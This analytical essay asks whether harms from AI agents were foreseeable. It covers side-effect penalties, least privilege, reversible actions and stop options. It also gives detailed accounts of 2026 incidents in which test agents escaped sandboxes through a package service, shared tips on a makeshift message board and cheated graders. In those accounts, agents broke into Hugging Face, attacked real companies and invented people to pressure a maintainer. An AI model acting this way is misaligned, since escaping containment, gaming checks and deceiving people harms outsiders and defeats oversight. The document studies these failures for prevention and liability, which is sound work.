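This reply is too broad, because it applies to almost everything. New employees and new software are unpredictable too, and a company cannot decide how much to spend on prevention just from knowing that something unexpected may happen. The reply justifies cheap general precautions for most agents, and expensive ones where an agent could do great damage. It also depends on the company knowing what the agent can access, and PocketOS did not know this.

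### Did developers choose opacity?

Andrew Selbst, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Elizabeth Kumar argue that opacity comes partly from engineers' choices about abstraction. As Abungu explains their argument, abstraction means describing a component only by its inputs, outputs and the relationship between them. The designer of a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and does not ask where they come from. By drawing that boundary, the designer also implicitly claims that some things are someone else's responsibility.

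Abungu extends this to autonomous agents. Developers choose the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because it performs well, even though its billions of interacting parameters make it hard to interpret. They also choose to give a model a reward and let it find its own strategy. In Abungu's view, the model's opacity and autonomy result from these decisions, so developers should not be able to use them as an excuse.

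One objection is that such systems are intrinsically unpredictable, and abstraction merely hides this. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete, because developers could have reduced the unpredictability by thinking more about the known risks. Another objection is that the whole industry builds models this way. Abungu replies that an industry's customs can fall short of reasonable care.

Developers may not have had a capable and transparent alternative. Abungu suggests decision trees, rule-based systems and shallow neural networks, but accepts that developers often reject them as less accurate or harder to scale. For general-purpose agents, this understates the difference in capability. No decision tree can read a vague complaint about a program, find the fault among thousands of files and repair it. For that kind of work, developers could only choose between an opaque agent and no agent,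 so opacity alone is poor evidence of a design failure.

The argument works better for narrow tasks. The storage company could have used a short script to delete test volumes that nobody had read for 90 days. But a transparent system can also cause harm. A script that deleted every large, unread volume would have destroyed the backups too, although someone who read the script carefully would have had a good chance of noticing the danger.

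Developers who cannot make an agent transparent can still decide what it may do, how quickly its actions take effect and whether it may stop. These choices clearly have alternatives, so they are a better test than transparency of whether a practical precaution was available.

### Penalties for changing the world

Some researchers tried to build caution into an agent's objective. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising any change to the environment. Between about 2018 and 2020, two groups developed versions of this penalty that did not need a list of things to protect.

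Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which penalises an agent for making situations impossible or harder to reach. Let *s* be the state after the agent's action and *s*′ the state if it had done nothing. Let *R*(*s*, *x*) be how easily the agent can get from *s* to another state *x*, from 0 for impossible to 1 for easy. If there are *N* possible states, the penalty is

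*d*(*s*, *s*′) = (1/*N*) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′, *x*) − *R*(*s*, *x*), 0),

and the designer subtracts β*d* from the reward, where β sets how cautious the agent should be.

Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example can stand in ten places, and the vase is either intact or broken, which gives 20 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all of them, ignoring how long it would take. Once the vase is broken, the robot can no longer reach the ten states with an intact vase, so *d* is 10/20, or 0.5. The direct route, which breaks the vase, is now worth 4 − 0.5β, while the route around it is still worth 3. The robot goes around whenever β is greater than 2, even though the objective contains nothing about vases. Opening a door would carry no penalty if the robot could close it again.

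Alex Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation. This penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, called auxiliary goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the most the agent could expect to achieve on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and let *a*₀ be doing nothing. Then

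Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀)|,

and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*),

where *R* is the ordinary reward, λ sets the degree of caution, and one choice for Scale is the total of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*₀).

In the storage example, suppose the auxiliary goals are restoring the database and searching old logs quickly, and the agent could score 10 on each if it did nothing. It can either delete the backups, which saves $3,400 a month, or compress the logs, which saves $3,100. The calculation below uses the saving in thousands of dollars as the reward.

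| Action | Reward | Restoring | Searching | Penalty ÷ Scale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the backups | 3.4 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.4 − 0.5λ |
| Compress the logs | 3.1 | 10 | 9 | 0.05 | 3.1 − 0.05λ |

The agent prefers to compress the logs if λ is above about 0.67, but does nothing if λ is above 62. The example is slightly unrealistic, because somebody who lists "restoring the database" as a goal has already thought of the backups. But Turner and colleagues found that even randomly generated goals made agents more careful in small simulated worlds. The penalty also counts improvements, which gives the agent a reason not to acquire abilities it doesn't need.

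Neither method transfers easily to real software. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that such measures work only in fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because the agent must observe the state of its environment. The robot's room has 20 states, whereas a cloud account with 1,000 volumes, each either present or deleted, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states.

Overman and Bayati tested a related penalty on language-model agents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three fixes for each of 300 software faults, and secretly told it to plant a security flaw in about half of the most thorough ones. They scored every fix with ten calls to a weaker model, and the penalty measured how far a fix's scores differed from those of the most minimal fix. With a target of 5%, the method chose a sabotaged fix 5.0% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing the most thorough fix. But the share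 of faults solved fell from 29% to 14.3%, barely better than the 12% from always choosing the most minimal fix. The experiment tested deliberate sabotage, not accidental side effects. The method also adjusted its caution after learning whether each chosen fix was sabotaged, which a company often wouldn't know.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the powers that its task requires. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes Progent, a system that runs outside the model and applies this rule to each tool call, so the limits do not depend on the agent's judgement. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, making the forbidden action unavailable prevented violations even by agents that had lost their instructions about limits.

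The drawback is that somebody must decide in advance what the task requires, which is hard if the agent chooses its own method. Credentials that covered only test volumes would have protected the backups, but the storage bill would have stayed over budget.

Least privilege also fails if the agent can break through the barrier that enforces it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their sandbox through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. On 5 and 6 July, after an earlier compromise, OpenAI had removed a shared password from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable routes. Within days, agents were reaching the internet through a different flaw in the same service. OpenAI still considers least privilege essential, but its report advises companies to use several independent controls and not to assume that any one will hold.

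### Reversible actions

A company that cannot predict an agent's mistakes can try to make them reversible. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves a copy of the affected data before any destructive action. *POLAR* (2026) scores actions by how reversible they are. It also describes an earlier system, STRATUS, that records an agent's actions and reverses them if something goes wrong. In Perrow's terms, delays and backups loosen the coupling, because they give people time to stop a failure from spreading.

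*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully undoing an action: a complete record of the previous state exists, the agent or user can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a sent email from the sender's records, for example, does not make the recipient forget it. *Parallax* recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the local system.

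Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. About 62% only read information, and 115 of the other 203 were in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and when one of the authors reviewed 150 of them with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 resulting ratings matched the originals. If the people classifying the tools find it this hard to decide what an agent can undo, an ordinary company may too.

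They also used recordings of agents at work to estimate how often people would have to approve actions. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run and for 22% of all actions. Requiring approval before any change would have led to 1,895 requests, so the finer classification did not reduce interruptions. Saving copies of files in advance would have removed only one request. They could not measure from the recordings how much harm the approvals would have prevented, because nobody was there to approve or refuse anything.

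Undoing an action can itself cause harm. In another experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file and then somebody else made a legitimate change. Restoring the original copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's change. A method that compared the versions kept the later change if it was in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits for somebody to resolve. The two-day delay in the storage example avoids this problem because the action has not happened yet, but it also delays the savings.

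### Removing impossible tasks

Agents are more likely to look for a forbidden route when no permitted one exists. In an example from OpenAI's report, an agent in training had to publish a post on a test website with a particular "updated" time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted access to the machine, used this to give itself administrator powers, and then used those powers to change the time. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

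ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the July incident, had 898 tasks, and no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of them. During the test, agents left messages for each other on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. This does not prove that removing the unsolved tasks would have prevented the trouble. Some may merely have been very difficult, and agents probably spent longer on them.

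Removing such tasks also has a drawback, because developers use very hard tasks to find out what a new model can do, and the next model may solve one that no model has solved before. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks, but that it is difficult to guarantee that every problem has an intended solution, given the scale of its training and occasional technical failures. Outside training, people often cannot tell in advance whether a task is possible. The storage company's manager, for example, may not know whether the agent can get the bill under $9,000 without deleting something important.

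### Letting the agent report that it is stuck

If developers cannot remove every impossible task, they can give agents an acceptable way to fail. Zhong and colleagues tried this on software-repair tasks whose tests contradicted each other. They told models to submit a set phrase if they found an error in the task, which ended the attempt and flagged it for a person.

| Change | Effect on cheating | Effect on ordinary tasks |
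|---|---|---|
| Option to stop and flag the task | GPT-5: from 54% to 9%; o3: from 49% to 12%; much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1 | Relatively small loss of performance |
| Hiding the tests | Almost none succeeded | Lower performance |
| Making the tests read-only | Stopped edits to the tests, but not other methods | Performance better than with hidden tests |
| Not allowing repeated submissions | Average fell from 38% to 33% | Average success fell from 83% to 80% |

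The stop option worked well for the OpenAI models. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are impossible, and cheats at GPT-5's rates. It would fake about 27 results without the option and four or five with it. If the agent also wrongly gave up on 2% of the possible tasks, people would have to deal with 19 false alarms as well as the genuine ones. Most companies would probably accept that, but given the result for Claude Opus 4.1, they should test the option on the model they use.

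Training can undermine the option if it rewards only apparent success. In the earlier toy calculation, gaming was worth 0.28 when a checker caught one attempt in five, so a reward of 0.3 for honestly reporting failure would make reporting better than gaming. But 0.3 is also more than the 0.1 the agent could expect from honest work on a hard task. The agent would give up on hard tasks it could sometimes have completed, unless the developer rewarded honest reports only after checking that the task was impossible.

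### OpenAI's production safeguards

OpenAI's August 2026 report says that the system prompt (standing instructions) and harness (the software connecting a model to its tools) that its customers use can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure outside its task by a factor of more than 100. After the July incident, the company built a test of how often a model attempts this while working on ExploitGym. It compared the customer set-up with the light, generic instructions it normally uses to evaluate research models. One passage attributes the reduction to the ChatGPT set-up, and another describes a similar reduction with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in "preliminary experiments".

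This is good evidence for premise 4, because the prompt and harness already existed and did not depend on a list of the routes an agent might take. The Codex prompt encourages the agent to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. But "can" may describe the best result rather than the typical one, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the harness. Part of the drop might also come from agents making less effort on the hacking tasks. OpenAI ran the original tests without its safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It is less obvious that telling an agent to stay within bounds would have spoiled that measurement.

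Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a widely used agent. If an agent compromised infrastructure in one run in 100 without the safeguards, it would still do so in about one run in 10,000 with them.

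## Whether the 2026 test-environment break-ins were foreseeable

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the end of September, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Meta and Google had also disclosed that agents under test had acted against real outsiders. These cases are a harder test of the four premises than the storage bill, because they weren't invented to fit the premises. The organisations involved also published dated accounts, so readers can often separate what people knew at the time from what they worked out later.

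### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without direct internet access, but the agents got onto the internet through Artifactory, the service that supplied their software packages. They found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online and used them to begin breaking into the company's systems. OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

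The middle column below comes from OpenAI's later investigation, so it includes much that nobody knew at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training, stuck on tasks they could not finish, probed Artifactory and left notes there for other agents | OpenAI does not describe anyone noticing |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw an agent using the notes as a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
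| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of Artifactory | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the test and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity put Artifactory out of service | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and closed the routes they knew of. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
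| 8–10 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody had yet noticed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody had yet noticed |
| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research cloud | An alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and on 20 July they made the connection with Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

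The record may be incomplete. US congressman Greg Casar complained that OpenAI had not told him how many times its models had obtained unauthorised internet access. He also wrote that OpenAI had let its tests continue after both the June and July alerts. This is accurate for June, but in July the hacking tests resumed only after repairs.

It is also unclear when OpenAI learned of a similar episode. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that other OpenAI agents used a largely dormant German wiki for roughly two months to share tips on cheating in tests. The programmer Simon Willison dates the agents' first posts there to 24 May, after some trial edits on another wiki page. Unnamed employees told Reuters in September that they had known for weeks, but they may not have known before July. OpenAI did not say when it found out, so the wiki cannot yet count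 as a warning that the company missed.

### What the incentives predicted

The evidence for premise 1 is strong here. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 (of 898) that no model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that during training, agents had learned to probe systems outside their tasks, especially when their tools were missing or broken. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden program but got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Such probing became more common over a training run that helped produce the main model involved.

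However, OpenAI measured this increase only after the break-in, when it reviewed old training records. The increase helps explain why the agents behaved as they did, but OpenAI could have used it as a warning only if someone had looked for it sooner.

The agents' reason for attacking Hugging Face would have been hard to predict from the objective. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that most of these agents already had the correct flag through cheating. They kept going because they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort did not raise their scores.

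A developer who drew a causal diagram of the real grader would therefore have found no path from Hugging Face's servers to the score. The diagram would have shown that agents might cheat to get the flag, but not that hundreds of them would attack another company to get around a check that did not exist. An agent's behavior depends on how it interprets its objective, and an agent that can read about its own test may infer an objective the developer never wrote.

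OpenAI let METR and the safety research group Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour. Their review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had started with an impossible task.

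The review is less informative about what OpenAI should have foreseen. It mostly covers 7 to 13 July, leaves out the earlier incidents in training, and does not examine how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

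### A "rare and unexpected confluence of events"

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which tasks were impossible, models persisted for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew models away from their goal. If three independent events each have a 10% chance, all three will coincide once in 1,000 times on average.

But these events were not independent. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the message board if they had harder tasks or worked on them for longer. Suppose 22% of agents get an unsolved task, half of those keep going long enough to search for a way out, and half of the searchers find the message board. Then 5.5% of all agents would find it. The two 50% figures are invented, but the result is not far from what happened. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.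 If there were 30,000, the 1,200 that used the board were 4% of the total. With that many agents, even behavior that is rare for any one of them can be almost certain to occur at least once.

The three events are also hard to call unexpected. OpenAI's results showed that no model had solved the 198 tasks. OpenAI had chosen to let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to measure the most they could do. One team had seen the messages in May, and responders had seen them again in June. Perrow's normal accidents involve combinations that nobody thought of, but here the agents had already combined all three at least once before July.

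The same report concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a critical commentary, objects to this wording: "Not should. Could. Yikes." But OpenAI's blog post, published on the same day, says the signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The second wording is a vague admission of fault, since it does not identify which signal should have led to which response.

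### Before May and by July

By April 2026, a competent developer had good reason to expect agents to cheat on impossible tasks. METR had reported widespread cheating in 2025, *ImpossibleBench* had measured it on tasks that nobody could complete honestly, and Alibaba had described how its ROME agent opened an outside connection during training. AISI published its study of cheating rates only in July, too late to inform that expectation.

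OpenAI had also foreseen, in general terms, that agents might escape. It writes that it designed the sandbox's network controls partly to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic, and that it had tested the sandbox. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws. If the agents had broken into Hugging Face in early May, without any earlier escape, OpenAI could have argued fairly well that it had taken reasonable care.

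That argument would still have had weak points. Many sandboxes used one shared password for Artifactory, and Wijk and colleagues understand that the software was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity separate. Somebody who examined the set-up could have noticed that agents might leave messages for each other there. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run them on these tests. However, an engineer who worried about these risks in April would have had no evidence that this particular sandbox leaked.

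By 7 July there was such evidence. Suppose an engineer had thought in April that there was a 10% chance that these agents were good enough to find a way through almost any shared service. If they were, a takeover within two months was 90% likely, and if they were not, it was 1% likely. Learning on 5 July that agents had taken over Artifactory should have raised the engineer's 10% to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

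These numbers are invented, and a different starting point would give a different answer. But a takeover should have changed almost anyone's opinion considerably. Closing the known routes would not have reversed that change, because the agents had shown they could find such routes, and the next test would give similar agents similar tasks and the same service. The agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

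OpenAI's best defence is that the relevant knowledge was scattered across teams. It says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or did not realise how much it mattered. But its responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier. The manager and the database team had the same problem. Here, the teams belonged to a single company, which could have required them to share what they knew.

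OpenAI also had practical precautions available. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym, initially cut off all outgoing network access from the sandboxes and stopped agents from using Artifactory. It could have done the same two weeks earlier, though this would have delayed some research. It could also have taken the narrower step of restarting the tests with the reasoning monitors switched on. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors that existed in July would probably have performed worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from this incident.

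### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes these to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. A wider search in August found a fourth incident, from January.

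In one case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was told to attack shared its name with a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company in four runs. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company, then stopped when it concluded that its target was real. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. A stop option like the one Zhong and colleagues tested might have helped.

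In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, Claude attacked real systems because it had false information about where it was. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now thought the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that they were on the real internet.

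Anthropic's experiments support the correction, at least for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted that model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed it was allowed to attack.

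Anthropic also wrote that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents, but that they did not represent "categorically new failure modes". These statements are compatible. Anthropic had seen milder failures of the same type, such as a model that searched for users' credentials during a task, but it had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. The milder cases are weaker evidence that the January incident was foreseeable, because some of them involved models that Anthropic reported on after it happened.

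Ordinary testing would have been unlikely to find this behaviour. The three incidents found in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, so a test of 500 runs would have had only a 2% chance of including even one. But when Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, so three runs would have had a 99% chance of revealing the behaviour. The difficulty was therefore in thinking of the scenario, which could then have been tested in an afternoon.

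Newer models still took harmful actions in about 30% of these simulations. Anthropic is unsure how much the simulations reveal about real-world behaviour, because the models took these actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic could have prevented the incidents without predicting any of this behaviour. It believes they would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet, as everyone involved had intended. Either company could have checked this on its own in a few minutes by trying to open an outside website from one of the machines, so divided control is a poor excuse. Anthropic wrote in July that such a check could have prevented the incidents, and that both companies could have reviewed their records more thoroughly. Those records had contained the evidence from January for about six months.

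The instructions were also a missed opportunity, because they did not list which systems Claude could attack. Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept Claude off the internet. This may be too optimistic for Mythos 5, given how that model dealt with inconvenient evidence, but it fits Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often once Anthropic added hints that the attacks were unauthorised.

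### The AI Security Institute's deliberate internet access

UK AISI's case differs because the institute deliberately gave its agents open internet access, so they did not have to break out to reach it. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, explains that the access was meant to let agents download tools and work as a capable human attacker would during a hacking exercise. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

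In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI wrote that the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The deception of strangers was more surprising than an attempt to find answers online. But the broader type of incident, an agent in a hacking test attacking real outsiders, had just been international news. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and the unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI, a public body, had little time to revise its procedures, but it could have paused one exercise within those four days.

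The institute's more damaging reason for missing the danger is that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The original judgement may have been right, but the institute's job is to measure how fast models are improving, so it was unusually well placed to see that the judgement needed review.

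Several precautions were available. AISI already limited network access in all its other kinds of evaluation. It had no monitoring designed to watch this exercise as it ran, so a general security tool raised the alarm. Nobody had told the agents what internet use was allowed, as OpenAI also points out. AISI explains that such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside its scope. The mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

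A short supervised trial would probably have revealed the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must have misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If runs were independent, a trial of ten would have had about a 90% chance of including at least one such case. The real chance was probably somewhat lower because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

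### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got onto the internet while training on a search task for which it had been given only a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further.

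After July, OpenAI almost certainly foresaw this type of event, and it had planned for it. Its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did catch the event. OpenAI reported that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. In July, by contrast, the agents had been back on the internet for more than 11 days before an alert exposed them.

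Training already penalised this kind of escape, but the agent tried it after its built-in search tool and a direct attempt to reach a search engine had not turned up what it was looking for. A penalty evidently discourages such behaviour without ruling it out.

The published accounts do not establish how hard the gap in the filter was to find, so it is unclear whether the gap was a design failure. In August, OpenAI had promised regular automated testing of this kind of barrier. Stopping the agent may also have been harder than detecting it, since TechSpot reported in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that "its kill switch failed". Even so, the harm was slight, partly because OpenAI had assumed that a barrier might fail.

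### Verdicts on the four cases

The table judges the July break-in at two dates, because the evidence available to OpenAI changed so much between them.

| Case | Type foreseeable? | Path foreseeable? | Warning | Affordable precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as of April | Yes, in general terms | No | Published research and one similar case elsewhere | Separate passwords and existing monitors, though OpenAI had tested the sandbox |
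| OpenAI, as of 7 July | Yes, specifically | Only that Artifactory was a likely way out | Strong: escapes in May and a takeover in June | Delay the restart, or cut off Artifactory |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the internet was open | No | Milder misbehaviour, and unread records | Check the connection |
| AISI | Yes, but perhaps not the deception | No | OpenAI's disclosure four days earlier | Limit network access, or watch a short trial |
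| OpenAI, September | Yes, and OpenAI planned for it | Unclear | Strong: the July break-in | Monitoring, which worked |

Meta and Google have disclosed less detail. Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic had foreseen the danger of agents reaching the internet, since both intended to prevent it. They failed to confirm that their barriers worked, or to react properly when one did not. The fact that many organisations had similar incidents therefore does not show that even a competent developer would have missed the danger.

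### How much hindsight could change the verdicts

The break-ins look more predictable now than they did at the time. In July, a security expert named Woodward told Scientific American that the OpenAI agent had not invented a wholly new kind of hacking, and that letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". The newsletter Transformer called the incident "a textbook case of misalignment". Both comments came from people who already knew how the test had ended, just as the mock jurors who blamed the city already knew about its flood.

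The blogger thezvi (2026) wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the incident was "exactly what has been predicted", but that readers would have dismissed the same events as "too on the nose" if somebody had posted them as fiction. People who had worried for years about AI agents escaping could fairly claim to have predicted this type of event, though few would have expected hundreds of agents to divide up the work on a message board made from a package service.

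Hindsight affects the judgement about 27 June most. The alert concerned suspicious network activity during a test in which agents were supposed to attack things, and on-call staff may see many such alerts that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI has not published how many it received that month. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the staff ignored an obvious warning or made a reasonable decision about one that looked like all the others. The internal team's observation in May is also hard to judge, because OpenAI has not said whom the team told or how serious the team thought the matter was.

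Judging the decision to resume testing on 7 July requires much less hindsight. By then responders had found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of the service connecting the sandboxes to the outside world, and they had traced earlier suspicious activity to the same test. Given those facts, some security engineers who had never heard of Hugging Face might accept the repairs as sufficient and restart the test with the same service two days later, but few would probably agree to do so without anybody watching the agents.

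Hindsight bias is less of a concern in Anthropic's case than in any of the others, because the missing check did not require predicting anything. Anthropic told Claude as a fact that there was no internet access, and someone writing that instruction in January could have checked whether it was true.

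## Fault and product defect in law

Anthropic could have checked its test machines' internet connection in minutes, but that alone does not make it liable. Someone would first have to claim a kind of loss that the law compensates. A court would then apply negligence law, which concerns careless conduct, or product defect law, which concerns the thing a company supplied. Foreseeability matters in both, and a lawsuit can fail over it at several points.

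### Where foreseeability enters a negligence case

To win a negligence case in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the breach and the injury were connected closely enough for liability (proximate cause). Abungu explains that courts consider foreseeability when they assess duty, breach and proximate cause.

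In one of Abungu's hypothetical cases, a hospital lets an autonomous agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies.

| Element | Who usually decides | What must be foreseeable | Question in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Judge | Depends on the state | Did the developer owe patients any care? |
| Breach | Jury | A risk serious enough to justify a precaution | Should the developer have tested how the agent ranks urgent patients? |
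| Proximate cause | Jury | The general kind of harm | Is death from a delayed operation the kind of harm that testing should have prevented? |

States differ most over whether foreseeability should help decide if the defendant owed a duty. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed it from that decision and leave it to the jury. Most states still consider it when deciding duty, and some judges closely examine the facts of the particular injury. A judge who finds no duty can end the case before a jury hears it.

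At the breach stage, jurors consider how likely an injury was, how severe it could have been, and what the defendant could have done about it. The exact injury does not have to be foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they took the same risk. Similarly, two companies that give identical agents the same broad credentials are equally careless, even if only one loses its backups.

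Proximate cause requires the injury to be of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. The burned boy in Edinburgh won although nobody could have predicted the explosion, but Abungu notes that American plaintiffs can still lose because their injury happened through an unexpected chain of events. A developer's lawyers therefore have some reason to describe what its agent did command by command.

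### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), after a barge broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard and sank. If *P* is the probability of harm, *L* the loss and *B* the burden of a precaution, a defendant who skips the precaution is careless when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a contractor runs the storage agent for the company, and losing the backups costs the company $10 million. For $40,000, the contractor could have installed software that refuses to delete a volume until it has restored the same data from another copy. Assume the software would certainly have prevented the loss.

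| Chance of the loss during the contract | Expected loss | Cost of the precaution | Was skipping it careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $40,000 | Yes |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | $40,000 | No |

Even if everyone agrees about the cost, the loss and what the agent did, the case still depends on whether the estimated probability of the loss is above 0.4%, and few companies have good data for that estimate. Jurors also know that the backups were lost. The flood experiment suggests that this knowledge would raise their estimates, and here a small increase is enough to change the verdict.

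Not knowing the probability is a weaker excuse than it seems. If the contractor had thought 1% and 0.1% equally likely to be right, it should have used the average, 0.55%. The expected loss would then be $55,000, which justifies the precaution.

The number of customers also matters, because a developer may have to guard against a danger that each customer could reasonably ignore. Suppose a software company sells the agent to 100 similar businesses, each with a 0.1% chance of losing $10 million. The expected losses total $1 million. If the company has to write the protective software only once, for $40,000, it is careless to leave it out, even though a contractor with one customer would not be.

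Some precautions, such as the two-day delay on deletions, impose so little burden that the estimated probability of harm hardly matters. A company that skipped a free, five-minute check of an internet connection would find it very hard to defend itself by arguing that harm was unlikely.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic, though they consider the same factors. Some scholars reject it for bodily injuries. Abungu cites Gregory Keating's view that the law should require people to prevent physical harm as far as they reasonably can, rather than weigh injuries against savings.

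### Abungu's proposal on duty

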